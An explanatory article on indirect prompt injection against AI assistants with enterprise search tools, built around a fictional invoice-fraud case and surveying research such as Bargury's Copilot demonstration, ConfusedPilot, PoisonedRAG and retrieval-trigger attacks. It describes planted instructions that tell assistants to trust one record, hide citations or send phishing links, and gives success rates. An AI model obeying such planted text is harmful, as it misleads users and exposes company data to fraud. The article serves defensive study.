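# How prompt injection overrides enterprise search plugins in AI assistants

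## How an assistant answers from an enterprise search tool

An enterprise search tool is a function that an AI assistant can call to search a company's own records, such as its email, shared files and chat messages. Microsoft 365 Copilot and the business editions of ChatGPT both use such tools. The assistant's language model learned from text that did not include, for example, last week's invoices, so the assistant looks them up, adds what it finds to the model's input, and returns an answer with references. More office software is adding these tools. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced that the agent inside Excel could search a company's files, email, meetings and chats, with the feature on by default.

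Prompt injection is possible because a model reads its instructions and the documents it retrieves as one run of text, so it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction if someone has worded it that way. Anyone who can add text to a company's records can therefore try to steer the AI assistants its employees use, without touching the search software. An assistant might rely on one planted document and ignore the rest, cite a file that does not support its answer, or gather private data and send it out.

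### One request, from question to answer

In this fictional example, Maya works in accounts payable at a furniture maker. A payment to Pellwick Packaging, its carton supplier, is due, so she asks the company's assistant for Pellwick's bank details. The furniture maker has five records that mention Pellwick or are relevant to paying it.

| Record | Origin | Content | Can Maya open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
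| Supplier register | Spreadsheet kept by the finance team | Pellwick Packaging, vendor 4417. Eastmoor Bank, account ending 2093. Checked by phone 12 February. | Yes |
| Invoice email | Pellwick's accounts office | Invoice 1182 attached. Please pay into our usual account, ending 2093, within 30 days. | Yes |
| Contract message | Teams chat, from Dev in purchasing | Pellwick's contract runs to December. Our contact there is now Ruth Amsel. | Yes |
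| Payment policy | Document from the finance director | Before acting on any change of bank details, phone the supplier on the number already on file. | Yes |
| Legal memo | Legal department's private folder | Pellwick may owe us a refund for late deliveries. Do not circulate. | No |

A model's context is all the text it reads before it writes its next output. When Maya sends her question, the context already contains the developer instructions, which the assistant's maker wrote to tell it how to behave. *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), the slides from a Black Hat talk by Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, reproduces the instructions that Microsoft 365 Copilot's chat used at the time. Zenity's researchers extracted the text from the running product and a few words were garbled, so it closely approximates the 2024 instructions but can't be relied on for the current wording.

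Most of those instructions concern tone, formatting and forbidden content, but they also describe a function named `search_enterprise`. It takes a query in ordinary language or keywords and returns Microsoft 365 search results as a JSON string, which is structured data written as plain text. The rule for using the function appears later, under the model's limitations, where the model is described as having no knowledge of the enterprise: "I have to rely on results from search_enterprise to get enterprise knowledge." So Copilot trusted its search results at least partly because of an English sentence in its context.

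Given the instructions, the tool description and Maya's question, the model first writes a call, such as `search_enterprise("Pellwick Packaging bank details")`. The call is only text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), published when the company first connected its chatbot to outside services, explained that a language model can only emit text by itself, and that "to actually follow these instructions you need another process." In a modern assistant, that process is ordinary software that recognises the call, runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text.

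Zenity Labs' *Inside Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes how this loop worked when an assistant had many tools to choose from. An orchestrator listed candidate plugins based on the user's prompt and any context already fetched. A language model then selected the plugin, function and inputs, using descriptions the plugin's author had written. The software ran the function, and the model wrote its response from the result and everything else collected so far. Filters checked almost every stage for injection attempts, among other things. Copilot could also repeat the loop, querying its data sources again based on earlier results. If Maya's first search had found only the contract message, a second one might have looked for invoices.

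The query doesn't have to repeat Maya's words, either. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for companies building their own assistants, rewrites a question before searching, using signals from the last ten turns of the conversation. This can turn a vague follow-up such as "and their account number?" into a usable search for Pellwick's bank details.

The search tool ranks the company's records by how close they are in meaning to the query, drops the ones Maya may not open, and returns the rest as text, which is called the tool result. Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot's RAG System* reported that a file reached Copilot's model with its title, file type and time of last modification, followed by the word "Snippet" and an extract. Zenity Labs' *How Copilot Reads Your Emails and Teams Messages* reported that emails came with the sender's name and address, the time of receipt and a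 type marker, and that Teams messages had an extra field inside the extract for the person who wrote the message. Maya's model would therefore have had some evidence that the invoice email came from Pellwick and the contract message from Dev, but that evidence would have been words in the context, like everything else.

By the time the model answers, its context has grown in stages, and several people have contributed to it.

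| Stage | Text added to the context | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | Developer instructions and the description of the search tool | The assistant's maker |
| Question | Maya's request for Pellwick's bank details | Maya |
| Search call | The function's name and a query | The model |
| Tool result | Extracts from four records, with their labels | The finance team, Pellwick's accounts office, Dev, the finance director |

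The model now writes that Pellwick's account is at Eastmoor Bank and ends in 2093, and that someone checked it by phone on 12 February. It cites the supplier register and the invoice email, which appear on Maya's screen as links she can open. In Copilot in 2024, the details behind such links were sent to the user's application separately, and according to Black Hat, the model did not receive them. The application could show a genuine link to the supplier register whether or not the register supported the sentence beside it.

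Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching relevant records and adding them to the context so that the model can answer from them. In its simplest form, the system searches without the model asking it to. Zenity Labs described Copilot as working this way, with the system searching first and then sending the model the developer instructions, the user's prompt and the relevant files together. In the other pattern, which the `search_enterprise` instructions fit, the model writes the search call. Published accounts of Copilot include both patterns. Maya would not notice the difference, and it offers little protection against injection because the model receives the records as text either way.

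### Whose permissions the search uses

The legal memo never reached Maya's assistant. *It only sees your slice*, an essay on workplace assistants, quotes Microsoft's documentation: Copilot "only surfaces organizational data to which individual users have at least view permissions." According to the essay, the system removes results the user isn't allowed to view before passing the rest to the model. This permission-aware search is a real protection, because a model cannot reveal to Maya a memo that was never in its context, however the request is worded.

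OpenAI's business products similarly keep the source service's permissions in place, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Administrators separately decide who may use a connected service, which actions it allows, and when ChatGPT has to ask first. Some connections use the employee's own account, while others use one that an administrator manages. With a shared connection, the employee's own permissions may no longer limit access.

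Even when the check works perfectly, it leaves two gaps. Maya's question needed two records, but the search could draw on everything her account can open. The check also tests only whether the user may read a record. The invoice email passed because Maya is entitled to read her own mail. The check does not test whether Pellwick's accounts office, or anyone else who can write to her, should influence how the assistant handles the other three records.

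### Plugins, functions, connectors and apps

A tool is any outside function a model can call, and product names for it have changed about once a year. OpenAI introduced "plugins" for ChatGPT in March 2023, defining them as tools designed for language models. The list of enabled plugins and their documentation went into the model's context so the model could choose which to use. One of them, a retrieval plugin that companies could host themselves, searched files, notes and emails, and was a direct predecessor of the search tool in Maya's assistant.

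OpenAI judged that this plugin had no external effects because it only added search results to the session, and named data authorization and privacy as the main risk. In the same announcement, the company reported that its testers had found ways for plugins to carry out "sophisticated prompt injection" if released without safeguards. These statements now seem inconsistent, because prompt injection works through text added to the session, and a tool that only reads can deliver that text as well as one that acts.

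In June 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, which let developers describe their own functions in a structured format and get structured calls back from the model. Developers still had to connect each assistant to each service separately. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), published in November 2024, provided a common standard like the one OpenAI had predicted in its plugin announcement. An MCP server is a program that offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The assistant's software fetches the list, shows it to the model, passes the model's calls to the server and brings back the results. OpenAI tells users that MCP servers give its coding agent, Codex, more tools or shared information.

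Companies then sold ready-made links to services such as Gmail or Google Drive under the name "connectors". OpenAI replaced that word with "apps" in December 2025, when it opened its app directory, according to the technology news site Notebookcheck. "Plugin" has since returned with a wider meaning. OpenAI moved the app directory into a plugin directory on July 9, 2026, and its *Plugins in ChatGPT* defines a plugin as a bundle that may contain written instructions for a task, connected apps, templates and extensions. Some of these bundles contain no callable tool, which is one reason to use the word "tool" for the function itself.

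The names have changed, but the mechanism works much as it did in 2023. Microsoft now offers a preview of an MCP server for searching Microsoft 365, and its tool description is a long paragraph of instructions to the model. The model must call the tool for any request that "could plausibly be answered using organizational content", unless a more specialised tool exists. If the search finds nothing, the model must say so instead of answering from general knowledge. These rules are sensible, but they are still text that the model reads alongside the records it retrieves.

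### How a working tool can serve the wrong person

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to make the model disregard its developer's rules. In an indirect injection, someone other than the user or developer places instructions in material that the model will read later. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes indirect injections as arriving through a separate data channel, such as text from databases or websites. A company's email and shared folders are also such channels.

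Suppose that a sixth record about Pellwick arrives in Maya's inbox and contains instructions telling her assistant how to treat the other records. Bargury's 2024 demonstration, which also concerned a supplier's bank details, used this method. The search tool still works correctly. It receives a sensible query, finds a matching record, confirms that Maya may read it and returns the text. But the model, which had been following a rule to rely on what the search returns, may now follow an instruction in the results instead, such as to rely on this record alone or to run a different search before answering.

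That is a tool override, an injection that changes how the model uses a tool or its results while leaving the tool's own code intact. The developer's original rule is still in the context, unchanged, but the model has acted on a different sentence. This makes the fault hard to find by examining the tool. Copilot's audit log, as Zenity Labs described it when the product ran on GPT-4 Turbo, listed the files accessed and the plugins run but not the chat transcript. An overridden request could leave much the same entries as a legitimate one, plus an entry for an additional email.

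The official vocabulary has moved in this direction. In late 2023 MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains ATLAS, widened the catalogue to cover generative AI, in an update that MITRE (2023) announced jointly with Microsoft. Technique AML.T0053 dates from that October and was originally called "LLM Plugin Compromise". MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists its renaming to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" under September 2025. "Compromise" suggests that someone has broken into the plugin, so a defender would look for a bug in its code. Under the new name, the tool may be working as intended, but an adversary has got the agent to call it. The entry's text fits that reading, since it describes adversaries using their access to an agent to invoke the tools it can reach, including some that the user could not reach directly.

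MITRE gives no reason for the new name in its log. The same release added techniques for AI agents, developed with Zenity, so MITRE may equally have changed the name to keep up with the industry's vocabulary. "Invocation" also doesn't cover every tool override. If the planted email only makes the model disregard the supplier register, the attacker has invoked nothing, because the only search that ran was the one Maya's question called for. That case belongs under ATLAS's separate entry for indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001. An email that triggers a second search, for records Maya never asked about, falls under both entries.

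## Trust boundaries between users, tools and the model

Maya's assistant reads text from Maya, its maker, several colleagues and a supplier, who have different rights over the assistant. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parties with different authority, so software should check the data there. One search request crosses four such boundaries. Most of the checks concern who may read a record, but prompt injection depends on who may give the assistant instructions.

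### Who may instruct the assistant

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, puts OpenAI's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. Tool results, file attachments, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default. Anthropic names three "principals" for its model Claude: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. Neither list includes people who write the emails an assistant retrieves.

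In Maya's company, those rules would divide authority roughly like this:

| Party | Example | Instructions it may give the assistant | Facts it may supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The assistant's maker | How to behave, within the model maker's rules | Background such as today's date |
| User | Maya | What to do, within the developer's rules | Anything about her task |
| Tool provider | The company that runs the search server | How to call its own tool, if the developer accepts its description | The results the tool returns |
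| Colleague | Dev, the finance director | None, unless Maya delegates authority | What they know from their work |
| Outside sender | Pellwick's accounts office | None, unless Maya delegates authority | Claims about its own business, for someone to verify |
| Impostor | A fraudster posing as Pellwick | None | None |

OpenAI also trains its models on a simpler ranking of system, developer, user and tool, in that order. Although tool output ranks last, a model that only settled conflicts between ranks could still follow instructions in it. For example, an email that tells the assistant to prefer it to other records may not conflict with anything Maya or the developer wrote. OpenAI says it wants the model to ignore malicious instructions in tool output, but acknowledged in the *Model Spec* that its production models did not yet fully match the document.

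### Four boundaries in one search

A record first passes from its author to the index, the searchable copy of the company's data. Before Dev can post in a Teams channel or the finance team can edit the supplier register, software checks that they have permission to write there. Email has no equivalent check because it exists to let other people, including strangers, write to Maya. Mail filters look for spam and malware, and a polite paragraph addressed to an AI assistant may resemble neither. The index may store the author's name with the text, but it does not record whether that author is allowed to instruct anyone's assistant.

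In 2024, Microsoft Teams let people at other companies message employees, and according to a Black Hat presentation, Copilot read those messages without distinguishing external senders from internal ones. The slides showed a real and a fake sender, both called Kris Smith.

The next boundary lies between the index and the tool result. The search tool checks that Maya may open each record and that the record is relevant to her query. This is usually the most careful check in the process, but it covers only permission and relevance, so a record can pass even if it is false or contains a paragraph written for the model.

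The tool result then enters the model's context. Software can check that the result is valid JSON, and many products also scan it for likely injections. The *Model Spec* advises developers to put untrusted text in specially marked blocks, or at least in a structured format such as JSON, because otherwise a model may mistake it for the developer's instructions. But formatting alone is a weak barrier. In 2024, Copilot's instructions described its search results as JSON, and Bargury's injection still worked.

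Finally, the model's output goes to another tool or to Maya's screen. For a tool call, software normally checks that the function exists, the inputs have the right form and the account has permission. It may also ask Maya to approve the call, but it doesn't usually check which text led the model to write it. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes the danger as a combination of a source, meaning a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The invoice email is a possible source, and a function that sends messages is a possible sink. A permission check on the sending function won't detect the connection between them.

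Asking users to confirm an action can help if they can see what they are approving. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that confirmations describe the actual external effect, including an email's recipients and attachment, because a bare "continue?" doesn't give users enough information to decide. Assistants usually don't ask for this kind of confirmation before showing an answer on the screen. The application can check that a link in the answer leads to a permitted address, but it needs a separate test to check that the sentence beside the link is true.

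### Permission to read and permission to instruct

Suppose a fraudster emails Maya from an address that resembles Pellwick's. He writes that Pellwick has changed banks, gives an account number ending in 7716, and tells any AI assistant to use this message and disregard other records. The mail server accepts the message because it is addressed to Maya. When she asks for Pellwick's bank details, the message passes the search tool's checks, just as the genuine invoice did.

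Every read check has given the correct answer. Tighter permissions wouldn't have helped either, since a rule strict enough to exclude this email would also have excluded the genuine invoice. The missing decision concerns a different pair of people and things:

| Question | What software compares | Answer for the fraudster's email |
|---|---|---|
| May this person read the record? | Maya and the record | Yes |
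| May this author instruct the assistant? | The fraudster and Maya's assistant | No, but nothing in the search process asks |

Access control determines who may read a record, but not whether the assistant should follow instructions in it. Companies can't store permission to instruct the assistant with each record, as they do with read permissions, because it depends on what the user has asked for. The finance director's payment policy contains an instruction to phone the supplier before acting on a change of bank details. If Maya asks about Pellwick's account, the assistant should tell her about the policy, but if she asks it to follow the policy and prepare the checks, it should act on the instruction. OpenAI allows for this kind of delegation, even when it is implicit, as when someone asks a coding assistant to add a feature and expects it to follow the project's instruction files.

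Attackers can exploit the authority a user delegates to a document. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to carry out security procedures from an internal wiki page, which an attacker has altered to include directions to turn off two-factor authentication. Because the user did delegate authority to the page, a simple rule allowing the assistant to follow instructions in wiki pages would let the attack through. OpenAI prefers that the assistant point out the suspicious directions and ask before making any changes.

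The fraudster could also leave out the paragraph addressed to the assistant and just state the new account number. That would be ordinary invoice fraud, and an assistant that refused every planted instruction might still repeat the false number. The phone call is Maya's protection against that. The added paragraph matters because it can make the assistant leave the supplier register and the payment policy out of its answer, and those records would have made her suspicious.

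### The first full account of indirect injection

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of attacks by someone other than the user. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's code.

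Researchers built test applications on GPT-4 and an earlier OpenAI model, with mock tools for searching, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat by hiding instructions in the code of web pages that its browser sidebar could read. Injected text steered the models in both settings. Bing Chat's filters missed instructions in web pages that they would normally stop if a user typed them, and the model usually kept following those instructions for the rest of the conversation.

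Several of the demonstrations would carry over to an enterprise search tool. In one, an injected email made the mock assistant read the user's address book and forward the message to other people, whose assistants could then read it too. In another, the model saved part of an injection in its notes and was compromised again in a new session. Greshake and colleagues also described attacks on the assistant's main job, such as making it give false summaries or hide particular documents and emails. They listed the ChatGPT Retrieval Plugin, which OpenAI had judged to have no external effects, among the systems that an attacker could reach by poisoning stored data.

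These demonstrations showed that attacks could work, but they included no success rates, and many used prepared content. Results were also uneven. Injections into the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot were much less effective in larger projects. Current models behave differently from those of early 2023, but assistants still combine instructions and retrieved text in one context.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched pages from 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed about 15,300 injections on the public web. In the main web sample, the sites' own operators had written roughly 81%, and comments and other user posts accounted for less than 2%. Some operators wanted to keep AI crawlers away from their content or detect them, which is less malicious than stealing data. Even so, a site owner's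 right to edit a page and let the public read it does not include the authority to instruct a visitor's assistant.

One template, on 540 pages of a single site, instructed models to treat the page as the authoritative source and trust no other. The fraudster wants the same tool override from Maya's assistant. In the study's 5,200 trials, with 13 models summarising web pages, compliance with the injections peaked at 8%, for smaller models given plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. These figures are reassuring about common, mass-produced injections but less informative about an email written for one company's assistant.

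### The confused deputy

Security engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there.

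The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records without anyone having to break in.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's authority for debugging output and Tymshare's for statistics, and no way to specify which one it was using. Checking for the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a single object that identifies a file and grants permission to use it, so a user would give the compiler a capability for the output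 file instead of typing its name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which the agent accesses a resource that it is permitted to access but the user is not. Maya's assistant doesn't fit this definition because its searches run with her own permissions. The definition could apply if the assistant searched through a shared connection that an administrator had set up with broader access.

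*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition that fits her case better, in which injected content manipulates an agent with legitimate authority into using that authority for the attacker's goal. Under this definition, the person without permission is the fraudster. He can't search Maya's mailbox, but her assistant can, and his email may cause it to do so. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats prompt injection as a way for untrusted content to use a human user's authority.

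This case still differs from Hardy's story in two ways. The Tymshare user ran the compiler himself, whereas the fraudster never uses the assistant. A closer parallel would be a compiler that read a comment in someone's source code and changed its output file to match. The second difference is more serious. Tymshare's programmers knew which lines of the compiler wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could attach the right authority to each. Maya's model produces every search call by the same process, from everything in its context, so no line of code separates the searches Maya requested from those prompted by an email. Giving the model a capability would limit what it could reach, but wouldn't show whose instructions it was following.

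### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Developers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases, and a careless website might build a query by joining its own SQL to whatever a visitor typed in a form. A visitor could then type SQL, and the database would run it. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, such as `SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`. The database receives the query and the supplier's name separately, so it treats the name only as a name, even if it contains SQL.

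In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued that comparing the two is dangerous. A database treats instructions and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces the difference. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and as David C put it, "there is only ever 'next token'". He concluded that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

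OpenAI's message format labels each message with a role, such as developer, user or tool. The application sets the role, so a fraudster can't change it by writing a different one in his email. These labels are useful, and companies train models to respect them. But a trained model's response to a label can vary with the wording of the text it reads, while the database's separation holds for every possible input. David C described training and labelling as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that lacks one.

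His argument concerns guarantees, so a low success rate in tests doesn't refute it. The argument doesn't show that attacks usually succeed, but it gives companies a reason to plan for some attacks to succeed, particularly when an attacker can keep sending emails until one works. David C proposed thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and reducing both the likelihood and the impact of confusion. He added that if a company cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use of a language model.

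### What code around the model can enforce

A system can keep data and instructions apart even if its model can't. The software that carries out the model's calls can refuse a forbidden action no matter how persuasive the injection was. David C makes much the same point and recommends safeguards outside the model that apply fixed rules.

The software developer Simon Willison likes the simplicity of a rule that came from his online discussion with Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Applied strictly, Maya's assistant would lose access to the supplier register as soon as it read Pellwick's invoice, because Pellwick has no right to open the register. That would block an ordinary second search. A looser version could let the assistant keep searching but stop it from sending messages and opening outside links. This would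 protect Maya's data but prevent some useful requests, such as finding an invoice and replying to it.

In the design by Surapani and colleagues, software decides whether to allow each tool call by considering who gave the agent its authority and where the text behind the proposed action came from. If the fraudster's email prompted a search for contracts with other suppliers, Maya's read permission would cover the search, but the email's origin could still stop the call. It is hard to establish that the email prompted the search when the model has read five records and Maya's question together. Information-flow control avoids having to guess the model's reasons, because software labels data by origin and restricts where it may go. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, had already related protection from confused deputies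 to this kind of integrity rule for conventional programs.

Rules about destinations can't prevent every leak either. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes narrowly scoped permissions for AI agents, proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. If Maya asks her assistant to reply to Pellwick, Pellwick is an authorised destination. A reply to which an injection has added a rival supplier's prices would still pass a check on the address alone, so the system also has to inspect the message or restrict which data can enter it.

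Even a perfect monitor of tool calls would have nothing to block if the only result were a wrong account number on Maya's screen, because the assistant would have run one permitted search and written one sentence. For a question this predictable, the company could have its software copy the number directly from the supplier register, with no model choosing between records. But it can't write a separate lookup for every question an employee might ask, and companies buy general assistants in large part to avoid that work.

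## How planted text reaches the search results

A planted record can influence Maya's assistant only if the search returns it. The text has to enter the index and rank high enough for her question. The fraudster posing as Pellwick gets his text into the index by sending an email, which then competes for rank with every other record Maya can open.

### Who can write to the index

An enterprise search tool may cover several kinds of record, and each has a different set of possible authors.

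| Route | Who can write | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows or guesses an employee's address | Spam and malware filters |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who can send one | Mail filters and the settings for outside invitations |
| Shared files | Employees with edit rights and invited guests | Folder permissions |
| Support tickets and reviews | Customers, or anyone who fills in the form | Sometimes a login or a moderator |
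| Web pages | The site's owner, and visitors if it takes comments | The company's choice of which sites to search |
| Documents drafted with an assistant | An employee, using text the assistant took from other records | The employee's own reading |

The risk from planted text depends on who can read it as well as who wrote it. The fraudster's email can appear only in searches of mailboxes that received it, whereas a file in a shared folder can appear in the searches of everyone who can open the folder. Support tickets are a problem because strangers write them and whole departments read them. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists tickets and product reviews as entry routes, and warns that they can carry instructions a human reviewer can't see but a model can read.

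### How the search ranks records

To measure closeness in meaning, many search tools use an embedding model, which turns each record, or each section of a long one, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When Maya asks a question, the software makes an embedding of her query and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

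sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the query's embedding and d is the record's, each a list of numbers. To get q · d, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. It then divides q · d by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

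Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. If Maya's query were (0.8, 0.6) and the supplier register were (0.6, 0.8), both would have length 1, and their similarity would be 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A notice about staff parking at (−0.6, 0.8) would score −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

The search then returns the k highest-scoring records, where the developer chooses k. In the invented scores below, k is 4. The legal memo doesn't appear because Maya doesn't have permission to open it.

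| Record | Similarity to Maya's query | Rank before the planted email | Rank after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's email | 0.85 | Not in the index | 1 |
| Supplier register | 0.82 | 1 | 2 |
| Invoice email | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
| Contract message | 0.64 | 3 | 4 |
| Payment policy | 0.61 | 4 | 5, so not returned |

The planted email has pushed the payment policy, which contains the rule about phoning the supplier, out of the search results. The policy ranked last because it never mentions Pellwick. Maya has lost her best warning before the model has read any of the fraudster's instructions. If k were 5, the policy would still reach the model, and the fraudster would need the model to follow his instructions.

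His email scores well because it is about Pellwick's bank details. The paragraph addressed to AI assistants is about something else, so it probably lowers the email's score. Sent alone, that paragraph might score 0.2 and never reach Maya's assistant. Planted text has to both match the question and influence the answer, and wording that helps with one can hurt the other.

### Poisoned facts and poisoned files

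RAG poisoning means putting misleading content or instructions into the material a retrieval system searches. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for an attack to succeed. The planted text must be among the top k results (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads that text (the generation condition).

Each planted text had two parts. The first was meant to get the text retrieved, and in the simplest version it was a copy of the target question, since nothing is more similar to a question than the question itself. The second was a short passage, written by GPT-4, that stated a false answer as fact. This passage contained no instructions to the model, so the attack was closer to ordinary fraud than to prompt injection.

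The researchers chose 100 questions from each of three public datasets, whose databases held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts, and planted five texts for each question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Tests of the separate parts on the first dataset, Natural Questions, support the division into two conditions:

| Planted text | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
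|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |

These success rates come from a setup that favors the attacker. The attacker planted five texts and the search returned five, so on average the planted texts filled nearly all the results. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that such attacks work only when poisoned texts outnumber correct ones in the results.

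In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial product, Copilot for Microsoft 365, with files stored in Microsoft's SharePoint. The attacker in their fictional company is an employee, a saleswoman named Eve. She shares a false sales report on the same subject as her manager's genuine one, hoping to mislead a director who asks Copilot about sales.

Eve's first attempt failed because Copilot presented both reports, with links, and the contradiction would probably have made the director suspicious. She then added a sentence claiming that her report took precedence over all others, and Copilot reported only her figures. The sentence worked at the beginning, middle or end of the file. When she added a request not to cite the file, the link disappeared from the answer. When she also marked the report as confidential, Copilot refused to answer the question, even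 though the genuine report was available.

A false sales report is naturally relevant to a question about sales, so Eve didn't need special wording to get her file retrieved. She also didn't need access to the director's other documents.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues also measured how long Copilot's index took to reflect changes. With 100 genuine documents on the topic and one malicious one, the override took 74 seconds to appear. With 500 genuine and 50 malicious documents, it took 406 seconds. After Eve deleted her report, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds, and it kept using a deleted genuine document for about 164 seconds. A confidential file that someone shares by mistake and quickly deletes could therefore still appear in an answer.

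Deleting the planted file may not end the problem either. If the director has pasted Copilot's answer into a planning document, the false figures are now in a file by a trusted author, and the search can retrieve that file for other people. These measurements concern timing in a 2024 product, so they don't show how often such an override would work today.

### Getting past the retrieval barrier

Many tests of indirect injection skip retrieval. For example, researchers might put the injection in the user's latest email and then have the user ask about the latest email. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether planted instructions would surface when people asked ordinary questions.

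They divided the planted text into a trigger fragment, which serves only to get the text retrieved, and an attack fragment, which carries the instruction. The combined text had to score higher than the fifth-best genuine record. Their attacker could add just one item and couldn't read the other records, so he didn't know what score he had to beat. But he could send text to the embedding model and get embeddings back, as any paying customer of a commercial model can.

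With that access, the attacker can have a program propose short strings of tokens, score each one with the attack fragment attached, and use the best ones to generate the next batch. The strings don't have to make sense to a person. A ten-token trigger cost as little as $0.21 per target question.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on 11 public collections, including biomedical papers, financial questions and encyclopedia entries. The smallest had about 26,000 documents and the largest 8.8 million. They took 100 questions from each collection and checked whether the one planted text appeared in the top five results. It never appeared without a trigger, but a trigger of five to ten tokens put it there almost every time in seven of the collections. Two harder collections, MS MARCO and ArguAna, needed about 15 tokens to reach rates typically above 80%. Copying the question in front of the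 instruction, as in *PoisonedRAG*, worked only about 20% of the time on ArguAna.

The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, while the number of documents made no visible difference. In the medical collection NFCorpus, where the attack always succeeded, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of about 0.64. In MS MARCO, the average was 0.75 when the attack succeeded and as high as 0.82 when it failed. This suggests that Maya's assistant is most exposed when she asks about something the company has few good records on, such as a new supplier.

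The attacker also benefits from knowing which embedding model the search uses. Triggers made with one small Qwen model worked on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time. But triggers made with OpenAI's model worked an average of 74% of the time across the models tested, so a good guess may be enough even if a company keeps its choice of model private.

The planted text that never surfaced without a trigger was an instruction unrelated to the questions. A fraudster's email about Pellwick's bank details is already relevant, just as Eve's report was. The retrieval barrier therefore protects better against generic injections than against ones written for a particular company.

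Once the search had returned the planted text, its effect depended heavily on the system. In simple question-answering setups, one planted document made most of the 11 openly available language models tested answer "Yes" to nearly every question. The researchers then built email assistants on two OpenAI models from 2024 and gave them a real employee's mail from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the bankrupt energy company's email. They used ten questions, planted one email for each and repeated every test five times. The figures below are for planted emails that combined a trigger, the user's question and an instruction.

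| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Make the assistant give a chosen answer | 16% | 4% |
| Add a phishing link to an outgoing email | 84% | 74% |
| Send a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Run a program that steals login keys, with one agent | 2% | 22% |
| Run the same kind of program, with several agents working together | 80% | 36% |

The search returned the planted email in at least 98% of these tests, so nearly all the variation comes from what the assistants did after reading it. The 80% success rate for stealing login keys occurred only with GPT-4o in a team of agents. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the program trusted it because it came from another agent, and never saw the planted email. A single GPT-4o agent ran the program in 2% of tests.

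In the test closest to Maya's case, the attacker wanted GPT-4o to give a specific answer, and it did so 16% of the time. That is much lower than the rate for the simple question-answering systems, but an accounts department would still find it unacceptable for payments. The test was small, with ten questions from one mailbox, and newer models may do better or worse.

The researchers also tried planting one false text instead of the five used in *PoisonedRAG*. On an older model, LLaMA-2-7B, copying the question into the text succeeded 58% of the time. *PoisonedRAG* reported 97% with five texts on the same model and dataset, so part of its success probably came from crowding out the genuine records.

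### Injections already on the public web

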